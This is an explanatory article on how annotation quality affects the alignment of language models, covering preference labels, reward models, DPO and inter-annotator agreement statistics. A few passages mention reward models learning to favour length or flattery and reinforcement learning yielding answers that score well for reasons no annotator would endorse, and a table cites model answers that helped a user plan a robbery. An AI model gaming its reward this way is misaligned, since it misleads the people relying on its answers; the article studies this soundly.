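# Annotation quality and the alignment of language models: effects on harmlessness, bias and truthfulness

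## What do annotators do when a language model is aligned?

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers first train it on a very large amount of writing, mostly from the web, and it picks up errors and abuse from that writing. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should know about a misconception that half the population believes, but should not assert it half the time. Alignment is the further training that steers a model towards the answers its developers want. Much of it relies on annotations (also called labels), which are judgements or example answers that a person, or now often another AI system, records for use in training or testing.

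Developers who pay for careful annotation expect it to produce models that understand instructions better and give fewer harmful, biased or false answers. Following a single prompt through the process helps explain why they expect this and where they could be wrong.

### Three ways to annotate one prompt

Suppose a user types: "My new neighbour has schizophrenia. Should I be worried?"

An annotator can write the answer herself as a demonstration, which is an example for the model to imitate. Her answer, which we will call answer A, might be: "Probably not. Most people with schizophrenia never hurt anyone. The risk of violence is somewhat higher than average when the illness goes untreated, so take a threat from him as seriously as you would from anybody else."

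Alternatively, the model has already produced two answers, and the annotator only has to pick the better one. Suppose the other answer, B, reads, "Yes. People with schizophrenia are violent and unpredictable, so keep your distance." Her choice turns the two answers into a preference pair. The label records that she preferred A to B, but not why or by how much.

An annotator can also rate a single answer on a scale or a checklist. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it made facts up, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class. An answer might get a 2 and a yes for denigration. These ratings are more informative than a lost comparison,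 but they are harder to give because the annotator needs a stable idea of what a 2 is.

### From label to model

Developers use demonstrations in supervised fine-tuning. They give the model the prompt and adjust its internal weights so that each successive fragment of the demonstration becomes more probable. Every word of the demonstration counts as correct. If the annotator put a false statistic into answer A, the model would learn it along with the good manners, and nothing in this stage would discourage the error. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in September 2026, Lambert (2025) contrasts supervised fine-tuning with preference training, which works on whole responses and also gives the model examples of what to avoid.

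Preference pairs enter by way of a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward r. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the method on Atari games and simulated robots before others took it up for language. To get from choices to numbers they relied on an assumption that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

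P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. Only the difference matters, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. Training then looks for rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all pairs:

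loss = −log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser)

Let the reward model currently give answer A a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. It then puts the chance that a person prefers A at 0.73. If the label names A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If a hurried annotator clicked on B, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31. What moves the weights is the slope of the loss, and that comes to 0.27 for the right label and 0.73 for the flipped one. So the mistake pulls nearly three times as hard, in the wrong direction. The imbalance gets worse as the reward model becomes surer of itself: with rewards of 5 and 1 the slopes are 0.02 and 0.98. (Correct labels on similar pairs pull back, so one slip rarely decides much.)

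Christiano and colleagues addressed this problem by adding to the formula a 10% chance that the human answers at random, reasoning that people make some errors even when the choice is obvious. The formula then gives every label a probability of at least 5%, which caps the loss from any single error at about 3.0.

Smaller decisions about data handling also matter. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each side and discarded pairs that the annotator could not compare. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties and had contractors rank between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, and an annotator who misreads one answer and puts it at the wrong end of the list reverses eight of them.

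Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the step that uses the finished reward model. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (in InstructGPT's case proximal policy optimization, PPO) shifts the weights towards answers that score well. The quantity to maximise is

expected reward − β × KL(model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answer probabilities have drifted from those it had after fine-tuning, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate.

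Annotators take no part in the reinforcement learning stage. Ouyang and colleagues had demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for about 33,000. The reinforcement learning then ran for 256,000 rounds on some 31,000 prompts without any human label, so a modest amount of human judgement had a large influence, for better or worse. If the annotators favoured confident answers and the reward model learned this preference, every confident answer in those rounds would earn a slightly higher reward. The stage also takes little computation. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) puts it at 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest InstructGPT model, compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3, the model it was built on.

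Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs but skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution: the best model gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn that equation round and the reward becomes β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry compares two answers to one prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

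loss = −log sigmoid(β log[p(winner)/p₀(winner)] − β log[p(loser)/p₀(loser)])

with p the model's current probability for an answer and p₀ its probability at the start. The arithmetic of the flipped label carries over unchanged. Pairs that the model orders "wrongly" get more weight, and a pair with a flipped label looks exactly like one that the model has got wrong. The difference is that the error now acts on the language model directly.

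Developers can use ratings in several ways. Ouyang and colleagues used them mainly to evaluate finished models. A developer can also convert two ratings into a preference pair, or use ratings to discard poor demonstrations before fine-tuning.

According to Lambert, stronger models have taken over writing most demonstrations since 2022, and preference training has become one of several stages, alongside reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Academic studies find that AI-generated preferences work about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

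### What the labels should teach

The usual slogan for the goal of alignment is "helpful, honest, and harmless". *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) adopts these three words because they are simple and memorable, but notes that they are ambiguous and that good behaviour will involve compromise between them.

In their guidelines for contractors, Ouyang and colleagues define a harmless answer as one that causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and no damage to property, the environment or institutions that people depend on. They also count biased language as harmful. Low social bias should still be treated separately, because a model can improve on one without improving on the other. InstructGPT, for example, produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but did not significantly improve on two standard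 tests of social bias. A model has low social bias if it treats groups of people fairly and without stereotypes. A model is truthful if its statements about the world are accurate and do not mislead. Ouyang and colleagues chose to measure truthfulness rather than honesty, because measuring honesty would require comparing an answer with what the model "believes", which nobody could observe directly.

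If clinical evidence supports answer A's sentence about untreated illness, truthfulness is a reason to keep it, because the user asked about exactly this risk. But some readers will remember only that sentence, which ties violence to a group most of whose members are no danger to anyone, so concern about bias is a reason to cut it. Harmlessness could favor either choice, since the warning might protect the user from a man in crisis or lead the user to call the police on a man who has done nothing. An annotator who prefers the answer without the sentence may be weighing the targets differently rather than being careless.

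Written guidelines can settle some of these cases, but they can also change. When contractors labelled InstructGPT's training data, they were instructed to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, they ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most tasks. They made an exception when little was at stake and one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless. The same choice between two answers could therefore be correct in training and incorrect in evaluation.

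Helpfulness and harmlessness do not always conflict, and *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) collects studies in which they improve together. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer in one task and tried to provoke harmful answers in another. Models trained on both sets of data were very helpful and much less harmful than models trained on helpfulness labels alone.

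### What makes a label good

"Quality" covers at least five things here, and a label can have one without the others.

A label is accurate if it is the one the guidelines call for. If they call for A and an annotator clicks B by mistake, the label is inaccurate. Someone has to decide which labels are correct. In the InstructGPT project the researchers did this, and they selected contractors partly for agreeing with their own labels.

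Consistency is whether an item gets the same label from another annotator, or from the same annotator later. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Annotators can agree and still be wrong, for example if they all believe the same false answer.

A label is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Ouyang and colleagues at first had contractors mark answers as "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how the text would eventually be used. They switched to narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content. Preference labels can also lose validity because, as Lambert notes, annotators tend to favour longer answers, certain formatting, good openings and flattery. Such labels may be perfectly consistent and still measure an answer's length instead of what they were meant to measure.

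Context is what the annotator knows when she judges. InstructGPT's contractors had not written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor could misjudge what a user wanted. In the example of the neighbour, it matters whether the user is idly curious or has already received threats, and whether the annotator can look up the evidence on schizophrenia and violence or must rely on what she has seen in films.

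Coverage is whether the people a model will affect have any part in judging its answers. About 40 contractors labelled the data for InstructGPT, and over 96% of the data was in English. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and none was over 64. The researchers acknowledge that their procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a specific group. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) states formally that, under the standard assumptions, the trained model reflects the population that supplied the comparisons. The accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models fell only from 72.4% to 69.6% when they had to predict the preferences of contractors whose labels they had not learned from. This suggests that the models did not depend heavily on individual quirks, but the contractors all came from one pool, so the result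 doesn't show how people with schizophrenia would judge answers A and B.

The Bradley–Terry model complicates coverage because it gives each answer a single score, and real preferences may not fit on one scale. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when they don't, the best-fitting rewards depend on which answers the developer sampled for comparison. Two teams that sampled different answers could therefore get faultless labels from the same people and still end up with different reward models.

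### The claim, and what would test it

The claim is that better labels produce a reward model (or, in DPO, an implicit reward) that ranks answers more as the guidelines intend, and that training on this ranking changes how the language model behaves, including on prompts that no annotator saw.

Better labels may fail to improve the model at any of several steps. The reward model may average out scattered mistakes so well that cleaner labels make no difference. Reinforcement learning may produce answers that score highly for reasons no annotator would endorse, even if the labels are good. Or the model may lack the knowledge that a truthful answer needs, and then the labels can teach it to hedge but not to answer correctly.

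A proper test would keep the base model, prompts, training recipe and number of labels fixed and vary only the quality of the labels. For example, one group of annotators might see the clinical evidence while another does not, or the experimenter might deliberately flip a known share of the labels. Each condition needs several training runs because runs differ by chance. The final measurement must also be independent of the annotators. If annotators who prefer long answers also grade the results, a model that has only learned to write longer answers will appear to have improved.

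The best-known results come from studies that were not designed to measure the effect of annotation quality. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, and InstructGPT models invented information in 21% of closed tasks such as summarising, against 41% for GPT-3. But GPT-3 was trained without human feedback, so these comparisons show the effect of having labels, whatever their quality. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, and both models did slightly worse than the one trained on the contractors' far fewer demonstrations. The prompts and kinds of task also differed, and the researchers attribute the gap to that, so the result does not show that quality matters more than quantity. *Constitutional AI*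 (2022) compares models trained on helpfulness labels with models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels, which varies what the workers judged but does not test how well they judged it.

An early experiment by Christiano and colleagues is closer to the right design, though it used simulated robots. On the same eight tasks, they trained agents with 700 human comparisons, or with 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true score. They also trained agents directly on the true score. On some tasks, agents trained on human feedback did better than those trained on the true score, possibly because people's judgements gave more useful guidance for learning. An experimenter who grades labels only by how well they match an official answer could therefore misjudge which set is better for training.

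## How is annotation quality measured?

Developers rarely have correct labels to check their annotators' work against, because they hire annotators to produce those labels. Instead, they measure quality indirectly, by checking whether annotators agree with one another, correctly label a few items with known answers, and give the same answer when a question is repeated. A reward model trained on the labels can also give some indication of their quality. Labels can do well on all of these measures and still be poor.

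### Agreement between annotators

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label:

P_o = items with matching labels / all items

Two annotators can agree on most answers but rarely agree on which ones are unsafe. Suppose Ana and Ben read the same 100 answers and each marks 10 of them unsafe. They give the same label to 86, so P_o is 0.86. Because they marked the same number unsafe, the 14 disagreements must split evenly, with seven answers marked unsafe only by Ana and seven only by Ben. That leaves three answers that both marked unsafe and 83 that both marked safe. They therefore agree on only three of the 17 answers that at least one of them marked unsafe, which are the answers a safety team cares about.

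Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this by comparing P_o with the agreement that two people would reach if they labelled at random but kept their own habits. Ana and Ben each say "unsafe" 10% of the time and "safe" 90% of the time, so chance agreement is

P_e = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82

and kappa is

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find it more intuitive to think in terms of disagreement. Ana and Ben disagree on 14% of the answers. If they labelled at random, they would disagree on 18%, so they disagree 78% as often as they would by chance.

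Raw agreement is 0.86 but kappa is only 0.22 because unsafe answers are rare. When nine answers in ten are safe, even labels assigned at random in that proportion mostly match. If each annotator had marked 50 of the 100 answers unsafe, the same 86 matches would have given a chance agreement of 0.50 and a kappa of 0.72. Vanbelle and colleagues therefore suggest measuring agreement separately for each category. Agreement on "unsafe" is the number of answers that both annotators mark unsafe divided by the average number that each marks unsafe, here 3/10, or 0.30. Agreement on "safe" is 83/90, or 0.92. Raw agreement is a weighted average of the two, and when harms are rare, "safe" gets nearly all of the weight.

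Krippendorff's alpha handles a wider range of data. Its formula is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher chooses how to count a disagreement. For safe and unsafe, a mismatch counts as 1 and a match as 0. For quality ratings from 1 to 7 she can use the squared difference, so that a 6 against a 7 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 7 as 36. Alpha also copes with missing labels, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, lists as a major advantage, and this suits large projects in which each annotator sees only a slice of the data.

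Alpha differs slightly from Cohen's kappa even for two annotators with no labels missing, although James describes them as equivalent in that case. Vanbelle and colleagues explain that alpha pools all annotators' labels to calculate chance agreement, then adds a small correction for sample size. For Ana and Ben, the difference is trivial (0.226 against 0.222). It grows if one annotator says "unsafe" much more often than the other, because Cohen's formula accounts for how often each annotator uses each label.

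Some researchers dispute that a low kappa indicates poor annotation here. Statisticians call the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the "kappa paradox", and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces it to data in which most items fall into one category. One objection, set out in *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, is that Ana and Ben may call most answers safe because they correctly see that most are, yet kappa treats this agreement as chance. Kappa also calculates chance agreement as if people always guessed, which is a poor description of how they label.

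Several alternatives address this objection. One version of kappa treats chance labels as flips of a fair coin, so chance agreement is 0.50 regardless of how often each annotator marks items unsafe. Gwet's AC1 sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items marked unsafe. For Ana and Ben this is 0.18, so AC1 is (0.86 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18), or 0.83. James notes that recent language studies with very unbalanced categories report AC1 alongside kappa.

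We can judge between these coefficients by supposing that Ben stops reading and marks all 100 answers safe, while Ana labels them as before.

| Measure | Ana and Ben each mark 10 unsafe | Ben marks everything safe |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on "unsafe" | 0.30 | 0 |
| Kappa with a fair coin | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.22 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.23 | −0.05 |

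Raw agreement, fair-coin kappa and AC1 all go up when Ben gives up, which seems to disqualify each of them as the only measure of agreement on harm labels. Cohen's kappa can be high even when unsafe answers are rare. If Ana and Ben had each marked ten answers unsafe and nine were the same, kappa would be 0.89. It is low in the original example because they marked different answers unsafe.

Alpha can be low even when annotators give similar ratings. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) reports an alpha of −0.043 for annotators who scored the coherence of written justifications from 0 to 10, although 92% of the paired scores lay within one point of each other. Nearly all the justifications received similar scores, so there was little variation for the annotators to agree about. The researchers reasonably conclude that the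 annotators had no large substantive disagreement. But the low alpha would still matter to a developer who wanted to turn such scores into preference pairs, because it suggests that the small differences between scores are not meaningful.

### What counts as a good kappa?

Researchers often describe these numbers in words. On a popular scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, 0.2 to 0.4 is "fair" agreement and 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate". *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, a study of child care centres, points out that Landis and Koch themselves said the cut-offs were arbitrary. Users of alpha commonly ask for 0.8 and accept values down to 0.667 for tentative conclusions. For fair-coin kappa, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) follows a convention that calls values below 0.40 poor and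 values of 0.75 or more excellent, which would rate Ana and Ben's labels as excellent even in the case where Ben has stopped reading.

A sensible minimum depends on the coefficient, how common each label is, how serious a mistake would be and how many items the annotators labelled in common. If Ana and Ben had agreed on five unsafe answers instead of three, kappa would have been 0.44, which counts as "moderate" rather than "fair". Because two answers can change the result this much, James asks researchers to report confidence intervals.

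An agreement coefficient is an average, so even a well-estimated one can hide patterns of disagreement. Annotators may agree on insults but disagree on medical advice, or one of ten annotators may account for most of the mismatches. In *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, Artstein (2012) treats reliability as a property of a process. In a handbook chapter, Artstein recommends using agreement studies to explore such patterns, whereas many projects use them only to accept or reject a labelling scheme.

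### Checking labels against an answer

Agreement coefficients compare annotators with each other. To find out whether the labels are correct, a developer needs some answers that she trusts.

The cheapest method is to mix in hidden test items with known correct labels and count how many each annotator gets right. This catches most people who click at random, but it also excludes some decent annotators. Suppose a project gives each annotator 20 hidden comparisons and keeps those who get at least 15 right. Someone who flips a coin has about a 2% chance of passing, but someone who is right 80% of the time has about a 20% chance of failing. More items would help. The developer also has to include enough rare cases. If the 20 items had the same share of unsafe answers as Ana and Ben's project, only about two would be unsafe, and an annotator could miss both and still score 90%.

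Hidden items also have to be clear enough for the developer to be sure of the answer, so they show how annotators handle easy cases. Annotators may handle difficult ones quite differently.

A developer can instead have an expert re-label a sample of each annotator's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, work out how much an expert would have to check. They imagine an annotator who judges a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. She then agrees with the expert with probability

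½ + cη/2, where c = 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½), averaged over the pairs

Here p is the chance that a careful annotator prefers the first answer and p_e the chance that the expert does. In a clear case, where both are 0.9, c is 0.64 and a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 82% of the time, compared with 50% for someone flipping a coin. When both are 0.6, c is 0.04 and the careful annotator agrees only 52% of the time, which no audit of reasonable size can distinguish from 50%.

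In many real pairs, neither response is clearly better. On three of the four public preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal inspector who knew the true probability of each preference would need to check between 100 and 500 labels per annotator to reliably tell careful annotators from careless ones. On the fourth, where most preferences were clear, far fewer would be enough. If each annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, the experts checking them would have to redo a large part of the work. A company that could afford this might as well have the experts do the labelling, though their labels would need checking too.

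Expert adjudication costs less because the expert looks only at items on which annotators disagree, which for Ana and Ben means 14 answers. The expert never sees the 83 answers that both called safe, so a mistake they both made will stay in the data unless the developer also sends the expert a random sample of the agreed items.

### Combining several annotators

Collecting several labels per item and taking the majority is a common way to raise accuracy without an expert. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

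0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. With five annotators, it would be right about 94% of the time.

This gain depends entirely on the annotators making independent mistakes. If all three believe the same myths and so get the same 20% of items wrong, the majority is right 80% of the time, and the developer pays for three annotators but gets the accuracy of one. If half of each annotator's mistakes are shared by everyone and the other half are independent, the majority of three is right about 87% of the time, and adding more annotators cannot raise that above 90%.

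Majority voting also gives every annotator the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a model that estimates each annotator's error rates and the true labels together. It starts from a provisional set of true labels, for which the majority vote will do. From these it calculates how often each annotator says "unsafe" when the provisional truth is unsafe, and how often when it is safe. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is unsafe:

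P(unsafe | labels) ∝ share of unsafe items × the product, over annotators, of P(this annotator's label | unsafe)

The same formula with "safe" in place of "unsafe" gives the value for that label, and the two values are rescaled to sum to one. The new probabilities are used to calculate new error rates, and the two steps repeat until the numbers barely change.

Suppose 10% of answers are unsafe and there is a third annotator, Carla. Ana marks 90% of unsafe answers and 2% of safe ones as unsafe, while Ben and Carla each mark only 40% of unsafe answers and 5% of safe ones. If Ana marks an answer unsafe and the other two mark it safe, the value for unsafe is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.032, and the value for safe is 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.016. The answer is therefore unsafe with a probability of about two-thirds, although the majority marked it safe. Ben and Carla miss so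 many unsafe answers that their "safe" labels are weak evidence.

Dawid and Skene assume that, for a given true label, annotators make mistakes independently. If Ben and Carla both fail to recognise a coded slur, they will agree with each other on every answer that contains it. The provisional truth will then match their labels, and Ana's correct flags will be counted as false alarms. The model can distinguish weak annotators from strong ones, but it cannot detect a blind spot that annotators share.

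It also needs several labels per item, and many datasets have only one. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) use the labels of similar texts instead. They represent each text as a list of numbers, find its two nearest neighbours, and assume that all three texts have the same true label, so that the three recorded labels can stand in for three annotators. They use how often such labels match to estimate a matrix T, which gives the probability that an item of each true class received each possible label. Their credibility score measures how far T is from the matrix of a perfect dataset.

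The score gives each class equal weight, which is useful when harms are rare. If 10% of the texts in a dataset are unsafe, and annotators mislabel 5% of the safe texts and 40% of the unsafe ones, only 8.5% of all labels are wrong, but credibility is 0.71 out of 1. The assumption that neighbouring texts should have the same label is riskier. A helpful reply to a question about poisons and a polite refusal can share most of their vocabulary, and one negation can change whether a sentence is an insult. When similar texts should have different labels, the method will report correct labels as errors.

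### Asking again in a different way

Many preference labels have no correct answer to check against. A developer can still test whether an annotator has a preference at all, because a real preference should stay the same when unrelated things change. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether annotations reflect genuine preferences and describe four such tests, drawing on sixty years of survey research.

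Repetition means showing an annotator the same item again later. If her ratings of a routine greeting vary widely, she probably has no opinion on it and is answering only because she was asked. Rewording means showing her two versions that mean the same thing. If her rating changes with the phrasing, she may be forming her judgement on the spot from whatever the words bring to mind. This test depends on the researcher's own judgement that the two versions are equivalent.

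An order test shows an annotator the same two answers twice, with their positions swapped. If the annotator picks the left-hand answer both times, the labels reflect the answers' positions rather than the annotator's preference. Developers can randomise the order for every pair so that a habit of clicking left adds random error instead of consistently favouring one model's answers. A cross-item test compares an annotator's labels on different items that involve the same value, to check whether the annotator takes a consistent stance.

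Liu and colleagues favour repetition as a cheap way to monitor annotators. In their model, an annotator gives a repeated pair the same label with probability

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where η is again the share of pairs that she judges carefully, and δ allows for some wavering by careful people. With δ at 0.1, someone who is always careful repeats herself 95% of the time, and someone who is careful on 80% of the pairs does so 86% of the time. An expert check on close calls, with c at 0.04, would give 52% and 51.6% for the same two people. Repetition therefore needs far fewer items whenever preferences are close, and nobody has to assume that the annotator and the expert share the same tastes.

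In the model, though, wavering is equally likely on easy and hard pairs, and the rest of the inconsistency comes from carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues found reason to doubt this in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human ratings, where inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and labelled unambiguous items consistently. Paying bonuses for self-consistency might therefore penalise thoughtful people who get the hard cases. It would also reward anyone who adopted a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer answer.

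None of the four tests can detect a consistent misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which means informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another, and something the user can act on to a third. Asked about the neighbour with schizophrenia, the first might choose the answer with the most accurate account of the risk, the second the one that calms the user down, and the third the one that says what to do about a threat. Each could repeat their choice a month later, under any wording and in any order, and the developer would still have measured three different qualities under the name "helpful".

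To find out whether annotators interpret "helpful" differently or want different things from a model, a developer can interview them about how they reached their decisions. She can also use differential item functioning, a technique from educational and psychological testing that compares people from different groups who are about equally strict overall and looks for items on which the groups still diverge. If they interpret the word differently, clearer guidelines may fix the problem. If they understand it alike but want different things, better guidelines will not make them agree, and the developer has to decide whose preference counts.

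Medical researchers sometimes use "validity" to mean agreement with a gold standard, as *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* does. That works when the gold standard, such as a biopsy, is independent of the people being checked. But a gold label for harmfulness usually comes from the same guidelines the annotators follow, so a high score against it shows only that they applied the guidelines as intended.

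### Signs in the reward model

Reward models provide an indirect measure that requires no further annotation. A developer trains one on most of the preference pairs, then counts how often it gives the chosen answer the higher reward in the remaining pairs. If the labels follow a pattern, the reward model should be able to predict them.

However, the held-back labels have the same faults as the rest. If 20% of them are flipped at random, a reward model that always ranks answers correctly will score 80%. Systematic error is worse because it can raise the score. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers, a reward model can easily learn this preference and will then predict their labels very well.

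Accuracy is also surprisingly insensitive to random error in the training labels. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets, and the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. This is probably because accuracy measures only which answer the reward model ranks first, not how sure it is. If 90% of careful people prefer answer A, flipping 30% of the labels lowers A's share to 66%, so the model becomes less sure of A but still ranks it first.

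A reward model's confidence reveals more about label errors. As Shen and colleagues added errors, the reward models' probabilities for the winning answers moved towards 0.5. This happened fastest with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and with votes from the LMSYS chatbot arena. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Anthropic labels may have contained more errors to begin with. They also found that the paired answers in the Anthropic data resemble each other much more than those in UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-written answers and rankings. This similarity is another possible explanation, because a reward model should be unsure about two nearly identical answers, however good the labels are.

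Calibration measures whether a reward model's confidence is justified. If the model is well calibrated, the first answer wins in 70% of the pairs where the model gives it a 70% chance of winning. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual shares, taken over groups of pairs with similar predictions. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels cut this error from 0.183 to 0.086, although bad labels would be expected to increase it. Perhaps the original reward model was overconfident and the flipped labels lowered its confidence. Good calibration therefore doesn't prove that the labels are clean.

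The reward gap applies the same idea to a single pair by subtracting the rejected answer's reward from the chosen answer's. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of −4 means that the reward model gave the annotator's choice a probability of about 2%. The annotator may have clicked on the wrong answer, or she may have been right and the reward model may have learned from other annotators' labels to reward longer, less accurate answers. Pairs with a large negative gap are worth rechecking by hand. Removing them automatically is riskier because, when annotation errors are systematic, the correct labels are the ones that get large negative gaps.

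Testing on an outside benchmark avoids grading a dataset by its own labels. On RewardBench, a standard collection of such tests, Shen and colleagues found that in one case a model trained on 10,000 pairs from a safety dataset scored higher than one trained on 140,000 of Anthropic's. The difference may reflect how well the data suited the task more than how carefully annotators labelled it. Judging annotators by the final language model would be more direct, but Liu and colleagues consider this nearly impossible for individual annotators because the result arrives late, is noisy, and reflects many annotators' labels at once, often mixed with AI-generated data.

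### Does high agreement mean good labels?

Agreement is the easiest of these measures to collect, and many projects report nothing else. This practice assumes, as Artstein and Poesio write in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, that data are reliable if the people who labelled them can be shown to agree, so "reliable" here means only that the labels are consistent.

Annotators can agree more often and still produce less accurate labels. If the three annotators who are right 80% of the time make independent mistakes, any two of them agree on only 68% of items, and their majority vote is wrong on 10.4%. If they all make the same mistakes, they agree on every item, and the vote is wrong on 20%. A developer who chose the dataset with higher agreement would therefore get nearly twice as many errors.

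Low agreement is more informative if each item has one correct label. Whenever two annotators disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement sets a minimum for the amount of error. Agreement cannot set a maximum, because both annotators can make the same mistake. Ana and Ben disagree on 14 answers, so they have made at least 14 mistakes between them, an average error rate of at least 7%. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed on about 27% of comparisons, which by the same reasoning would put their average error rate at 13.5% or higher. However, many of those comparisons probably had no single correct answer, in which case the calculation does not apply.

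It is also easy to raise agreement without improving annotation quality. According to James, the causes of high agreement include oversimplified or biased guidelines, tight deadlines that push people towards superficial judgements, and groups of experts who share the same bias. If a guideline told annotators to mark every answer that mentions mental illness together with violence as unsafe, kappa would be close to 1, but annotators would rate answer A, the accurate reply about the neighbour with schizophrenia, as no better than answer B.

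## How reliable are the labels in use?

Researchers can check an existing dataset by labelling part of it again. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, did this with the preference pairs that Anthropic's crowdworkers produced by chatting with a model and choosing between its answers. They randomly drew 80 pairs from the helpfulness data and 80 from the harmlessness data. Three members of their laboratory judged all 160, and the majority verdict counted. Unlike the crowdworkers, who had to pick a winner, the new annotators could also call both answers good or both bad.

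A majority of the three annotators preferred the answer that the crowdworker had rejected in 25% of the pairs, and found both answers bad in another 25%. All three gave different verdicts in fewer than 5%. In the remaining pairs, roughly half of the total, the majority either agreed with the crowdworker or liked both answers. Because the sample is small, each 25% could easily be 18% or 32% in the full dataset.

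These results do not show that a quarter of the labels are mistakes. The three researchers agreed only moderately among themselves (Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for three or more annotators, was 0.46). They also had to guess why the crowdworkers had asked their questions, which the crowdworkers themselves knew.

### Six causes of unreliable labels

Yeh and colleagues had the annotators write down their reasoning, then used these notes to sort the doubtful pairs by cause. The last two columns of the table show each cause's share of the pairs on which the three annotators disagreed and of the pairs in which they found both answers bad.

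| Cause | Example | Annotators disagreed | Both answers bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake | A user likes the idea of board games for a date and asks for others. The chosen answer offers to invent a game. The rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question, missing context | A user wants more things to do in San Diego. One answer suggests Legoland and the zoo, the other shopping and craft beer. | 28% | 0% |
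| Different criteria | A user wants software that reads e-books aloud. One answer asks about budget and format, the other names two products straight away. | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | A newcomer to a city asks how to meet people. One answer offers to find a service that can help, the other lectures on sociology. A strict annotator calls both useless, a lenient one prefers the first. | 37% | 0% |
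| Both answers harmful | A user who plans to rob a neighbour asks whether to go late at night. Both answers help with the plan. | 0% | 39% |
| Both answers false or irrelevant | A user explains the joke about why six was afraid of seven. Neither answer makes sense of it. | 4% | 36% |

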